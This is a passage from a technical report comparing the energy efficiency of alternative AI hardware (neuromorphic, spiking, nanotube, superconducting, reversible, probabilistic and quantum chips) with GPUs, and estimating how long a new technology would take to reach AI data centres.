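Intel's research chip Loihi 2 has 120 cores, each with its own memory and room for up to 8,192 neurons. The largest machine built from it, Hala Point, is fully digital and has 1,152 chips, with up to a billion neurons and 128 billion connections (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*). SpiNNaker2, from the German company SpiNNcloud, is also digital. *Neuromorphic computing at scale*, a 2025 review in *Nature* by Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues, lists an announced SpiNNaker2 system with 5.2 billion neurons and expected systems with more than 10 billion by 2026.

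These machines change the architecture but keep digital CMOS as the substrate for all their arithmetic. Other neuromorphic machines change the substrate too, such as Stanford's Neurogrid, which mixes analogue and digital circuits, and NeuRRAM, which uses grids of resistive memory. But the analogue machines on the review's chart have at most about 4 million neurons.

IBM's NorthPole keeps memory beside its computing units, as the brain does, but it multiplies 8-, 4- or 2-bit numbers much as a GPU would, instead of using spikes. Kudithipudi and colleagues leave it off their chart because neurons are not its basic units.

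### When sparse signals save energy

At each time step, a neuron in a spiking network either spikes or doesn't, so many spiking networks represent a number by how many times a neuron spikes over several steps. Five steps allow six values, from 0 to 5, which an ordinary network can represent in 3 bits. *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2024) uses this to pair each spiking network that runs for T steps with an ordinary network of equal precision, which uses log₂(T + 1) bits, rounded up.

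To get the number of spikes a neuron receives, multiply its inputs by the number of steps and by the activity, which is the share of inputs that spike in a given step. Yan and colleagues put the energy to send one spike to a neighbouring core at 3 picojoules, based on Intel's first Loihi chip. An ordinary network can send its numbers in a regular stream using 0.25 picojoules a bit, because it doesn't have to attach an address to each one. An addition takes about 0.05 picojoules. Yan and colleagues' results imply about 0.13 picojoules to fetch a 4-bit weight and 0.15 for a low-precision multiply-accumulate.

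The table applies these figures to one neuron with 1,000 inputs over five steps. It leaves out the updates to V, which add little to the total, and assumes that 80% of the ordinary network's inputs are zero, so the network can skip those multiplications.

| Picojoules | Moving data | Fetching weights | Arithmetic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, 3 bits | 750 | 130 | 30 | 910 |
| Spiking, 5% activity (250 spikes) | 750 | 33 | 14 | 800 |
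| Spiking, 50% activity (2,500 spikes) | 7,500 | 325 | 136 | 8,000 |

At 5% activity, the spiking network uses about 12% less energy than the non-spiking network. At 50%, it uses nearly nine times as much, or about twice as much if the chip streams every 0 and 1 instead of sending separate spikes. Yan and colleagues put the break-even point for five time steps at 5.7% activity.

They also measured how often neurons fire in working networks and used the results in their energy model. An image classifier with three time steps had 5.5% activity and used 1% less energy than the equivalent non-spiking network, but it classified only 82% of images correctly. With six time steps, it classified 93% correctly but used 82% more energy than the non-spiking network. Sorbet, a spiking language model, has about 20% activity, far above the break-even level.

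These are calculations, not measurements on a chip, and they cover only networks that count spikes. Each spike could carry more information in a code that also used spike timing. Still, the calculations make a fairer comparison than many published claims do. *Is Conventional SNN Really Efficient?* (2023) objects that researchers often compare spiking networks with ordinary networks that have not been similarly optimised.

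### Why many users favour GPUs

An event-driven chip saves energy by fetching only the weights for inputs that spike. This works well for one user. If 64 users share the chip and each input has a 10% chance of spiking for each user in a given step, the chance that an input spikes for none of them is 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1%, so the chip has to fetch nearly every weight anyway. A GPU also fetches the weights, but it has very efficient circuits for applying each one to many users at once.

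Yan and colleagues' model shows the same effect. For a network with four time steps and 10% activity, spiking saves energy when serving one user if signals cross fewer than 0.46 links between cores on average. When 64 inputs share each load of weights, the limit falls to 0.05 links. Published layouts for neuromorphic chips average between 0.64 and 1.5 links, above both limits.

### Training through a spike

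A spiking neuron's output jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and is flat everywhere else. A small change in a weight therefore usually doesn't affect the error, so the training program can't calculate which way to adjust the weight.

The common remedy is a surrogate gradient. The network spikes normally when it runs forward, but when the program traces errors backward, it treats the jump as a smooth curve. One choice for the curve's slope is 1/(1 + 10|V − θ|)². With a threshold of 1, a neuron at V = 0.9 gets a slope of 0.25 and one at V = 0.2 gets 0.012, so training mostly adjusts neurons whose V is close to the threshold. The program must also store V for every time step, which takes a lot of memory.

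Researchers can instead train an ordinary low-precision network and convert it. In Yan and colleagues' tests with one image classifier, conversion changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Either way, training usually runs on GPUs, so even if neuromorphic chips succeeded at inference, training would not necessarily move to them. Kudithipudi and colleagues hope for chips that learn locally, without tracing errors back through many layers, but they list lifelong learning of this kind as an open question.

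### A language model on Loihi 2

Abreu and colleagues, some of them at Intel, ran a language model with 370 million weights on 24 Loihi 2 chips. Each weight is zero, a positive constant or the negative of that constant, so the chip can replace matrix multiplication with adding and subtracting, and skip the weights that are zero, about 35% of the total. Instead of attention, the model carries a fixed-size memory from token to token, and part of that memory fades at each step, much like V in the spiking neuron. The neurons send 16-bit numbers, so the model is not a spiking network in the strict sense.

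The team compared it with models of similar size on an H100 and on Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and cameras. All the tests simulated a single user. The ranges cover texts of 500 to 16,000 tokens.

| Hardware and model | Tokens written per second | Joules per token written | Millijoules per prompt token read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2, no matrix multiplication | 41.5 | 0.41 | 3.7 |
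| Jetson, ordinary Transformer | 13–15 | 0.72–1.2 | 6.8–11.7 |
| H100, no matrix multiplication | 13–14 | 9.8–10.1 | 0.9–6.1 |
| H100, ordinary Transformer | 21–23 | 5.5–8.2 | 3.8–11.3 |

The saving over the Jetson is about twofold, which seems plausible for a small device. The saving over the H100 is larger mostly because the GPU was badly underused. At 16 bits the model takes up 0.74 gigabytes, which an H100 can read about 4,500 times a second. That limits it to about 4,500 tokens a second for one user, but it generated at most 23. At its rated power, an H100 would match Loihi 2's energy per token at about 1,700 tokens a second, or 38% of that limit. On long prompts, where it could process many tokens together, the H100 used a quarter of Loihi 2's energy.

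Abreu and colleagues call their results preliminary. They had estimated 0.059 joules per generated token from a test on one chip, but the 24-chip system used seven times as much. They expect to close much of that gap. The measurements also exclude the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back. The model averaged 39.6% accuracy on six language tests, compared with 41.1% for a Transformer trained as its baseline and 51.1% for Qwen2-500M, a somewhat larger model with better training.

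The complete model would need 31 chips, or one for every 12 million weights. At that density, all of Hala Point would hold about 14 billion weights, so the 128 billion connections in its specification are a poor guide to the size of language model it could run.

### NorthPole's larger models

NorthPole has run much larger models. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype rack of 288 cards with one chip each. Each chip stores its share of the weights and the users' conversations in its own 224 megabytes of memory. The rack has about 65 gigabytes of this memory in total, less than the 80 gigabytes beside a single H100, but it can read its memory about a thousand times as fast as the H100 can.

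The main test used IBM's Granite model with 8 billion weights, spread over 84 cards in six servers. IBM cut the weights to 4 bits and retrained the model for up to two weeks on eight H100s. The retrained model matched the original's average score on 19 tests. The system served 28 users at once, with up to 2,048 tokens each, and produced a token for each user every 2.8 milliseconds. The servers drew 10 kilowatts and produced about 10,300 tokens a second, or 0.97 joules per token.

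DeBole and colleagues don't compare this with a GPU, but a rough comparison is possible. An H100 needs 4.8 milliseconds to read 8 billion 16-bit weights, and in that time it could generate one token for each of 28 users. At its rated power, it would use 0.12 joules per token. Even if slow software and the rest of the server tripled that, the GPU would use less than half as much energy per token as NorthPole.

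NorthPole's weak result is probably due to idle cards. The 84 cards form a chain of 81 stages, and each user has only one token in the chain at a time while the model generates text. With 28 users, at least 53 stages are idle at any moment. When DeBole and colleagues halved the number of users to make room for longer conversations, the time per token stayed at 2.8 milliseconds, which also suggests that the cards had spare capacity. More users would fill the chain, but the chips have no memory left for their conversations.

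An earlier test of a model with 3 billion weights went much better. Sixteen cards generated 28,356 tokens a second on 672 watts, or 0.024 joules per token, excluding the server. IBM's chip is also efficient for its age. At 50 watts per card, it performs about 8 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, roughly half of Rubin's rating, despite being made in a much older 12-nanometre process.

| Model | Weights | Chips |
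|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 language model | 370 million | 24, or 31 with all its layers |
| Granite on NorthPole | 8 billion | 84 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on NorthPole (planned layout, no results) | 120 billion | 440 |
| A frontier model with a trillion weights | 1 trillion | About 3,700 NorthPole or 84,000 Loihi 2 chips, at the same densities |

DeBole and colleagues say frontier models have trillions of weights, so the last row may be too low. They argue that many businesses would do better with small models. If so, NorthPole could find customers without affecting the hardware that runs the largest models.

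### Whether better algorithms are waiting

Supporters of neuromorphic computing say these comparisons favour the GPU, because researchers developed today's AI models on GPUs and kept the ones that ran well there. Kudithipudi and colleagues make this argument and hope for an "AlexNet moment", in which a new algorithm shows what neuromorphic hardware can do. They think the breakthrough could come from a small machine, as AlexNet did. Chen and colleagues also think that existing hardware influences which algorithms researchers develop, and they include brain-inspired models in their plan for a thousandfold gain in AI efficiency over ten years.

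The argument is a reasonable explanation for the lack of evidence, but it provides no evidence itself. Kudithipudi and colleagues, who include staff of Intel and SpiNNcloud, acknowledge that the field has no formal proof of an advantage on an important problem. Quantum computing has such a proof for factoring numbers, and they think this helped it attract investment. They also report that the field lacks common benchmarks, as well as software that would let newcomers program the chips without knowing their details.

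An algorithm designed for neuromorphic chips may also make GPUs more efficient. With 16,000-token prompts on an H100, the model without matrix multiplication used a quarter as much energy per token as the ordinary Transformer. GPU makers can also adopt low precision and fixed-size memory, so neuromorphic chips keep an advantage only if the algorithm also depends on signals that are rare and irregular.

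Researchers can look for such an algorithm without neuromorphic hardware by simulating spiking networks on GPUs, though slowly, and measuring both accuracy and activity. If a spiking model with several billion weights matched a Transformer of the same size at less than about 5% activity, that would be a good reason to expect more from these chips, even before anyone ran the model on one.

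## New transistors and superconducting, reversible, probabilistic and quantum hardware

A chipmaker could replace the silicon in a GPU's transistors and leave the rest of the chip unchanged. Superconducting and reversible circuits would still do digital arithmetic but lose less energy each time they switch. Probabilistic and quantum machines do a different kind of calculation, so they also need different algorithms.

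### Transistors made of nanotubes or atom-thin sheets

A transistor's gate turns the current in a channel on and off. As the channel gets shorter, the gate loses control over the parts furthest from it, and current leaks through when the transistor should be off. Making the channel thinner keeps all of it close to the gate. *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (Frank and Edwards, 2023) describes a recent IBM design with silicon layers 5 to 7 nanometres thick and a gate 12 nanometres long. Much thinner silicon conducts badly, because electrons scatter off its rough surfaces. A carbon nanotube is only 1 to 2 nanometres across, and a single layer of molybdenum disulphide is about 0.7 nanometres thick. Both have smooth surfaces that avoid this scattering, so the gate could be shorter.

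The energy saving would be modest. At room temperature, changing the current tenfold takes at least 60 millivolts in any transistor that works this way, whatever its material. An off-current 100,000 times smaller than the on-current therefore takes at least 0.3 volts. If better conduction let chips run at 0.4 volts instead of 0.7, switching energy would fall about threefold. Stacking could bring a larger gain by putting arithmetic circuits very close to memory. Making silicon transistors takes temperatures that would destroy the wiring on a finished chip, but nanotubes and atom-thin sheets can be added on top at low temperature.

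Working chips made from carbon nanotubes or molybdenum disulphide still have only thousands of transistors. In 2019 researchers at MIT built a 16-bit processor from more than 14,000 nanotube transistors. In 2024 a Peking University team built a nanotube TPU with about 3,000 transistors, arranged as a grid of nine multipliers for 2-bit numbers. In 2025 a team at Fudan University made a 32-bit processor from 5,900 molybdenum disulphide transistors. It ran at about 1 kilohertz, while a GPU runs at about 2 gigahertz.

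The main obstacle is making billions of nearly identical devices. About a third of carbon nanotubes grow as metals, which a gate can't turn off. The MIT team designed circuits that tolerate one metallic tube in 10,000. Nvidia's Rubin has 336 billion transistors, so even with only one nanotube per transistor, a chip that size would have about 34 million metallic tubes to work around at that rate. With atom-thin sheets, manufacturers have to grow flawless layers across a whole wafer and attach metal contacts that don't impede the current. Another small processor would be weaker evidence of progress than a memory block with tens of millions of transistors, made in a commercial factory at the same spacing as today's silicon and running at a lower voltage.

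If new transistors succeed, the change may be almost invisible to buyers. Nvidia could sell the chip as a GPU, existing programs would run on it, and buyers would see another, somewhat more efficient generation. When Intel changed the insulator in its transistors from silicon dioxide to a hafnium compound in 2007, few customers had reason to notice. The gain would be part of the existing price-performance trend, so a forecaster who extends that trend shouldn't add a separate bonus for new transistors.

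### Superconducting logic

A superconducting circuit can represent a bit with one quantum of magnetic flux, the smallest amount a superconducting loop can hold. The switch is a Josephson junction, the device IBM abandoned in 1983. When the current through a junction passes a threshold, typically about 0.1 milliamperes, one flux quantum (2.07 × 10^-15 volt-seconds) crosses it. The switching energy is the threshold current times the flux quantum, or about 2 × 10^-19 joules. Frank and Edwards cite a projection that signal energy in conventional logic will level off around 2030 at about 2 × 10^-16 joules, a thousand times as much.

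The circuits have to stay at about 4 kelvin, or −269°C. A perfect refrigerator in a room at 300 kelvin would need (300 − 4)/4 = 74 watts of electricity for each watt of heat it removed. Real refrigerators need several hundred watts if they are large, and small laboratory coolers need thousands. At 400 watts per watt of heat removed, each switching event uses 8 × 10^-17 joules in total, and the thousandfold advantage shrinks to a factor of about 2.5.

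Before overhead is counted, superconducting circuits compare better on a whole multiplication. By Ho and colleagues' scaling, a 16-bit multiplier alone switches about 480 transistors per operation. The same number of junction switches would use about 0.04 picojoules with cooling, compared with 0.7 for an H100. But superconducting circuits also need junctions to copy signals and time operations, and a tenfold overhead would reduce that 18-fold gain to less than twofold.

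A newer design raises and lowers the supply current gradually, which loses much less energy. Researchers at Yokohama National University used it in MANA, a 4-bit processor with over 20,000 junctions, which they described in 2020. They reported that each junction switch used about 1.4 × 10^-21 joules, and estimated that the technology would be about 80 times as energy-efficient as 7-nanometre silicon, even including the energy used for cooling. They built the chip, but the 80-fold estimate compares circuits, not complete computers.

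Cooling does not get around the Landauer limit, the least energy needed to erase a bit. The limit is 75 times lower at 4 kelvin than at 300, but even a perfect refrigerator uses 74 joules to remove each joule released at 4 kelvin, so the minimum total is the same as at room temperature. Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, reports on a superconducting memory bit that flips for an estimated five times the physical minimum energy, with a claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips. If refrigeration takes 400 watts per watt of heat removed, that advantage falls to 2,500-fold. If the physical minimum in question is the Landauer limit at 4 kelvin, the bit and its refrigeration together use only about 27 times the room-temperature limit.

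Memory is a harder problem than cooling. A loop that holds a flux quantum at 0.1 milliamperes needs enough inductance that its wire must be micrometres long. Dense designs fit roughly a million bits on a square centimetre. At that density, storing a model's 70 billion weights at 8 bits each would take 56 square metres. The weights would have to stay in ordinary memory outside the coldest part of the machine, and the cables would carry heat in along with the data. Imec, a Belgian research institute, has proposed keeping that memory at 77 kelvin, where cooling takes much less energy.

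The American start-up Snowcap Compute predicted in 2025 that its superconducting chips would do about 25 times as much work per watt as the best chips of the time, including the power used for cooling. It planned a first basic chip for the end of 2026. A useful test would be to run a language model with a few billion weights and measure the electricity used by the refrigerator, the memory and the links between them.

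### Reversible computing

Reversible circuits avoid the minimum energy loss that Landauer's principle sets for erasing information, because they do not erase any. They therefore cannot use the ordinary AND gate, which does. A Toffoli gate, a standard reversible gate, takes three bits, passes the first two through, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends as the AND of the first two.

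| Inputs | Ordinary AND of the first two | Toffoli outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Each set of outputs comes from only one set of inputs, and applying the gate again restores those inputs. But intermediate results pile up. To clear them without erasing anything, the machine copies its final answer and then runs the calculation backwards, which roughly doubles the work. Neural networks suit reversible computing better than one might expect, because adding a product to a running total is reversible if the weight and the input are kept, since the product can then be subtracted again. Rounding the total or replacing negative numbers with zero, however, destroys information.

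Avoiding erasure saves energy only if the circuit also switches gently. Ordinary CMOS connects a wire abruptly to the power supply and loses ½CV² as heat, where C is the wire's capacitance and V the voltage. If the supply voltage instead rises steadily over a time t, much longer than the circuit's natural charging time RC (its resistance times its capacitance), then:

energy lost ≈ CV² × RC/t

A ramp ten times as long as RC loses about a fifth of the usual energy, and one a hundred times as long loses about a fiftieth. The rest flows back to the power supply, which must store and reuse it. Frank and Edwards describe a resonant circuit designed at Sandia National Laboratories to do this. In simulation it had a quality factor of about 3,000, so it would lose 2π/3,000, or about 0.2%, of its stored energy per cycle. That loss alone limits the saving to about 500-fold.

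Slowing down reduces the energy per operation only up to a point. The switching loss falls as 1/t, but transistors leak current all the time, so the energy lost to leakage in each operation grows with t. The total loss is lowest when the two are equal.

In an analysis they call preliminary, Frank and Edwards calculate that reversible CMOS could do up to about 400 times as much switching as conventional CMOS for the same power and area, on a chip that draws 0.01 watts. The advantage shrinks at higher power because, in their model, a conventional chip's speed rises in proportion to its power, while a reversible chip's speed rises only with the square root of its power. If that held up to an H100's power density of about 86 watts per square centimetre, the gain would fall to about fourfold.

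The economics are also difficult. Suppose a reversible version of the H100 ran ten times slower and used a tenth of the energy per operation. Matching one H100 would take ten chips. At 2023 prices ($30,000 for a chip and $3,000 for five years of electricity), the buyer would spend an extra $270,000 to save $2,700 on electricity. Reversible logic makes more sense where heat is the constraint, as in a chip with many stacked layers of transistors, provided that extra layers are cheap.

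Sandia finished designing a test chip in 2020, but Frank and Edwards's energy figures for its circuits come from simulations. Vaire Computing, a start-up working on reversible chips, reported in 2025 that a test chip had recovered part of its switching energy. The next step is to build a complete grid of multipliers, with its resonant power supply, that does the same work as a conventional grid using less total energy. The developer should also report how much silicon each grid needs.

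### Probabilistic and thermodynamic chips

Conventional chips spend energy to keep random noise from changing their bits. Probabilistic chips use the noise. Their basic unit is the p-bit, which keeps switching at random between two values, +1 and −1, and whose neighbours influence how often it takes each one. Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025), in *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models*, give the usual rule:

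probability of +1 = σ(2β × (Σ J × neighbour + h))

J is the strength of each connection, h is the p-bit's own bias, β sets how strongly the p-bit responds, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. With β = 1, no bias, and two neighbours that are both +1 with connections of 0.5 and −0.2, the sum is 0.3 and the probability of +1 is σ(2 × 0.3), or about 65%. If both neighbours switch to −1, the probability falls to about 35%. After many updates, the connections determine roughly how often each pattern appears across the whole network. Training adjusts the connections until the likely patterns resemble the training data.

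A single network of this kind handles varied data poorly. If it has been trained on images of both aeroplanes and dogs, it has to pass through unlikely patterns to get from one to the other, and the chance of each such step falls exponentially with how unlikely the pattern is. Jelinčič and colleagues, most of them at the start-up Extropic, instead use a chain of up to eight networks, each of which removes some noise from an image, so that every step is easy to sample.

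They estimate the energy per image as:

energy = networks × updates × p-bits per network × energy per p-bit update

Updating every p-bit in eight 70 by 70 networks 250 times, at 2 × 10^-15 joules per update, uses about 2 × 10^-8 joules. The headline result is that a GPU would use about 10,000 times as much energy for images of similar quality. The GPU's energy was calculated from its maker's rated efficiency, which favours the GPU, so this baseline is fairer than many.

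But Extropic had measured only the circuit that produces random bits. It simulated the networks on a GPU and took the other energy figures from a physical model. The images were small black-and-white pictures of clothing, and the largest model had about 50,000 p-bits. Jelinčič and colleagues also found that adding p-bits without adding connections could make the results worse, and they see no reason why wiring that is convenient on a chip should suit complex data. For small colour photographs, they combined p-bits with an ordinary neural network about a tenth the size of the one otherwise needed. The Quantum Insider's *Researchers Propose Thermodynamic Computing Architecture That Could Dramatically Reduce AI Energy Use* reports that the paper has since appeared in a journal, but its evidence is still simulations and one tested circuit.

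Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026) announces that the company has finished designing a large chip, the Z1. Its specifications are 269,568 p-bits, each connected to 16 others, and more than 50 million samples a second on less than 1 watt. If each p-bit updates 50 million times a second and the chip draws a full watt, an update uses 7.4 × 10^-14 joules. That is 37 times the figure in the 2025 paper and would cut the 10,000-fold saving to about 270-fold. The real power could be well below a watt, so measuring it would make this estimate much more reliable. The p-bits are also less dense than the 2025 paper estimated. It put a million on a chip 6 millimetres across (it prints micrometres, evidently by mistake), while the Z1 fits about a quarter of that number on a chip nearly 12 millimetres across.

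Extropic plans early access in 2027, along with a cluster of a billion p-bits. The cluster would need about 3,700 chips and have roughly 8 billion connections, about as many as a small language model has weights.

Language models are a poor match for this hardware, though. A model with 70 billion weights performs about 140 billion ordinary operations for each token, then makes one random choice to pick the token from a list of probabilities. Even if that choice used no energy, the saving would be almost nothing. To save much more, the chip has to do the multiplications too, and Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) proposes a way. It averages the p-bits' random outputs to get ordinary numbers, uses 4-bit weights, and gives each output only four inputs, where a large language model has thousands. A conventional programmable chip does the remaining work. Extropic claims an energy saving of over 100-fold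 against an H100, but this is an estimate for chips that were not yet available.

Averaging takes time and energy. The average of n samples has a typical error of up to 0.5/√n, so getting within half a step of a 4-bit scale can take 256 samples. At the Z1's maximum power, 256 updates of one p-bit would use 19 picojoules. A fully loaded H100 would use about 6 picojoules for the eight operations those updates replace. The Z1 could achieve a hundredfold energy saving only if it ran far below its maximum power, used much coarser numbers, or was compared with a mostly idle H100.

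Normal Computing, another American start-up, has run generative models on real chips. *Thermodynamic Computing System for AI Applications* (2023) describes its first prototype, a circuit board with eight coupled analogue cells. In *AI Inference Needs New Hardware*, Coles (2026) describes results from the prototype's successor, the CN101 chip. One chip generated handwritten digits, and six chips together generated small colour images. The pixels differed from a conventional calculation's by about 0.06, or about 15 of 255 brightness levels if the scale runs from 0 to 1.

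Coles, who works for Normal, also reports that the six chips needed 62 times fewer cycles when they ran all hundred layers of the calculation at once instead of one after another. The baseline is the same chips in a slower mode, not a GPU. Running all hundred layers for 1/62 of the time takes about 1.6 times as much work in total, so the method saves time but not necessarily energy, and Coles gives no measured energy saving. The "1,000x" often attached to the chip is a target, according to *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026) by ARIA, the British agency that funds part of the work. ARIA adds that nobody yet knows how far the approach can scale. Although the CN101 is called a thermodynamic chip, it is made of digital CMOS, so it would not count as a new substrate by the test used here. Normal says that its later machines will compute with analogue circuits inside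 memory.

The largest measured comparison with a GPU comes from optimisation rather than AI. *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* (2026) reports that a machine of that size reached a target solution 17 to 25 times as fast as a GPU, using 3.6 to 5.1 times less energy. The speed advantage fell to about 7-fold when the time to load a new problem was included. A dedicated chip could do better, but the measured energy saving is about 2,000 times smaller than the one modelled in Extropic's paper.

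Other p-bits use magnetic devices that flip on their own. Live Science's *Tapping into new 'probabilistic computing' paradigm* describes a version that researchers developed with TSMC and presented in December 2025. It adjusts the probabilities digitally and needs no data converters. Jelinčič and colleagues prefer plain transistors because manufacturers have not yet closely integrated these magnetic devices with commercial CMOS.

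Independent measurements of the Z1 would be the most informative next result, particularly how much energy it needs to generate an image good enough for people to use, compared with a current GPU running the best conventional model for the same task.

### Quantum computers

A quantum computer stores numbers in the joint state of its quantum bits, or qubits. Each added qubit doubles how many numbers the state contains, so 13 qubits hold 8,192, enough for the 8,000 inputs to one layer of a large language model. A single operation can change all of these numbers at once. This is why people expect quantum computers to speed up neural networks, which mostly multiply long lists of numbers by large tables of numbers.

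Loading ordinary data into that state removes most of the advantage. Preparing 13 qubits to represent 8,000 arbitrary inputs takes thousands of operations, and the layer's 64 million weights also have to enter the calculation. A GPU needs 64 million multiply-accumulates for the whole layer, so the quantum computer has no advantage left once it has read the weights.

Some algorithms assume a quantum memory that could deliver any mixture of stored numbers in a few steps, but nobody has built one at a useful size. Such a memory would need at least one working part for every stored number, and an ordinary chip with billions of parts working in parallel would also be very fast.

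Reading out the result is as difficult. Measuring the 13 qubits gives only 13 bits, which identify one of the 8,192 positions, and destroys the rest of the state. Positions holding larger numbers are more likely to come up. Recovering the whole list with an error of 10% would take about 8,000/0.1² = 800,000 runs, each loading the data again. Quantum operations are also linear, so a step such as replacing negative numbers with zero needs a measurement or a computationally demanding workaround after every layer.

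The best-known speed-up for this kind of mathematics comes from a 2009 algorithm by Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd that solves systems of equations. Its running time can grow with the logarithm of the number of equations, but only if the data load quickly, the table of coefficients has a convenient structure, small errors don't grow much in the solution, and the user needs only a summary of the solution, such as an average. In 2018 Ewin Tang showed that an ordinary computer with similarly convenient access to the data could almost match a quantum recommendation algorithm that had been a leading example of an exponential speed-up in machine learning.

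Quantum computers offer a smaller speed-up on search problems, but with fewer conditions. Searching N possibilities takes a quantum computer about √N steps. Suppose each check takes 1,000 operations, a GPU does 10^15 operations a second, and an error-corrected quantum computer does a million, which is optimistic. The two break even at 10^18 possibilities, after about 12 days. Against 10,000 GPUs, breaking even would take about 300 years.

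Quantum hardware has improved. In December 2024 Google reported that its 105-qubit Willow chip stored one error-corrected qubit, and that the error rate roughly halved each time the team enlarged the code protecting it. Useful algorithms need hundreds or thousands of such qubits and long sequences of operations on them. Coles, who led a quantum computing team and now works on a rival technology at Normal, writes that small, error-prone quantum computers have had no commercial effect in chemistry, optimisation or finance in ten years. Even with perfect qubits, loading data and reading out results would remain a problem.

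Quantum computers may still contribute to AI by simulating molecules and materials, where the input is short and the physics is quantum. The results could serve as training data for ordinary models. Chen and colleagues likewise expect quantum processors to work alongside conventional hardware on optimisation, simulation and some learning tasks. Forecasters should change their minds if a quantum computer beats the best GPU program at a machine-learning task on ordinary data, with the time for loading and readout included.

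### How much each would keep

The table ranks the five technologies by how much of today's software and manufacturing could still be used. The last column shows whether devices other than digital CMOS do most of the multiply-accumulates.

| Rank and technology | Software | Manufacturing | New substrate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nanotube or atom-thin transistors | Nearly all, including most chip designs | Wiring and packaging stay; the transistor layer is new | Yes |
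| 2. Reversible CMOS | AI models stay; circuits and design tools change | Nearly all, plus resonant power supplies | No |
| 3. Probabilistic chips | Most models need replacing or retraining | Nearly all, if the p-bits are plain transistors | Yes for the Z1, no for the CN101 |
| 4. Superconducting logic | AI models stay; circuits and design tools change | New materials, cooling and memory links | Yes |
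| 5. Quantum computers | Almost none | Little, plus new control electronics | Yes |

The order of the middle three depends on whether software or factories are harder to replace. If only manufacturing mattered, probabilistic chips would come first of the three. Extropic (2026) says that its chips use standard transistors and older production lines, so it would not have to compete with Nvidia for the most advanced lines. In July 2026 the company signed a letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce for up to $75 million, partly to prepare production at an American factory. If only software mattered, probabilistic chips would come last, because superconducting logic can do the same digital arithmetic as a GPU and run the same models.

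## How long a new technology would take to reach AI data centres

A photonic or analogue processor that works in a laboratory still has to become a product, win its first customers and then grow faster than the rest of the market, while GPUs keep improving. Calculating how large a lead the new technology needs and how fast its share can grow gives a rough idea of how long this would take.

### The lead a newcomer needs

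GPUs that become 40% more energy-efficient each year close a tenfold gap in about seven years. At 29% a year, which fits recent chips better, they need nine.

But a device that only matches the GPU on launch day gives buyers no reason to rewrite their software. Suppose they want it to be three times as efficient. If GPUs gain a fraction g each year and the product is T years away, then:

lead needed now = 3 × (1 + g)^T

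| Years to launch | Lead needed if GPUs gain 29% a year | Lead needed if GPUs gain 40% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6-fold | 8-fold |
| 5 | 11-fold | 16-fold |
| 7 | 18-fold | 32-fold |
| 10 | 38-fold | 87-fold |

The table assumes that the device doesn't improve while GPUs do. If it instead gains 20% a year and GPUs gain 40%, a tenfold lead lasts about 15 years rather than seven. But steady improvement requires a new chip every year or two, which start-ups struggle to afford. Groq's chip is made on a 14-nanometre process that was already old when the H100 appeared, and Golden and colleagues find that it performs only about a ninth as many operations per square millimetre as the H100. By their figures, Cerebras's CS-3 is rated at 54% of the power of the H100s needed to match its peak speed. But the CS-3 came out two years after the H100, and GPUs gaining 40% a year would close that gap in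 slightly less time.

GPU designers are also working to reduce the energy used to move data, a weakness that many rivals target. Computer Weekly's *Advancing to the next frontier of AI* (2026) reports a public conversation between Bill Dally and Jeff Dean, the chief scientists of Nvidia and Google. Dally said that a 4-bit multiply-accumulate takes about 10 femtojoules (10^-14 joules), and that fetching the data from external memory takes about 1,000 times as much. Nvidia's Rubin uses roughly 130 femtojoules per 4-bit multiply-accumulate at its rated power, so a device that replaced only the arithmetic would save less than a tenth of the energy. Nvidia is exploring memory stacked directly on the processor, which Dally expects to give ten times the bandwidth with less energy per bit. A rival that launches in 2032 may have to beat a GPU with memory stacked this way.

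### From 0.1% to a tenth of new capacity

Suppose a new technology supplies 0.1% of the AI computing capacity sold in a year, and its sales then multiply each year by twice the factor that all other sales do. The ratio of its sales to the rest doubles every year. To reach a 10% share, that ratio has to rise 111-fold, from 0.001 to 0.111, which takes log 111 / log 2 = 6.8 years. It would take 11.6 years if its growth factor were 1.5 times the others', and 4.3 years if it were three times.

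The market itself has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so this newcomer would have to raise its output fivefold every year, or about 56,000-fold in all. If market growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, a 1,700-fold increase would be enough.

Even 0.1% of the AI computing power shipped in a quarter is a lot of hardware. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million H100-equivalents, or 65.5% of a total of about 4.5 million. If the total has since grown on trend, it reached about 9 million in the third quarter of 2026, and 0.1% of that is 9,000. Lightmatter's photonic processor has about a fifteenth of an H100's speed at 16 bits, so the company would have to deliver about 135,000 processors a quarter to reach that share.

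### What digital challengers have achieved

Google's TPU is the most successful alternative to the GPU so far. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) describe its development in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*. Google had discussed special chips since 2006, but the few programs that would have used them could run on spare computers for almost nothing. In 2013 Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data centres. It then designed, built and installed the first TPU in 15 months, aiming for ten times the cost-performance of a GPU.

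The engineers avoided anything that might cause delay. The chip plugged into existing servers, was made with an ordinary 28-nanometre process and ran programs written in TensorFlow, Google's software. They left out circuits for skipping zeros so that the chip would be ready sooner. Six programs made up 95% of the work, and most had no more than 1,000 lines of code. On these programs, the chip's performance per watt was 30 to 80 times that of the processors Google compared it with.

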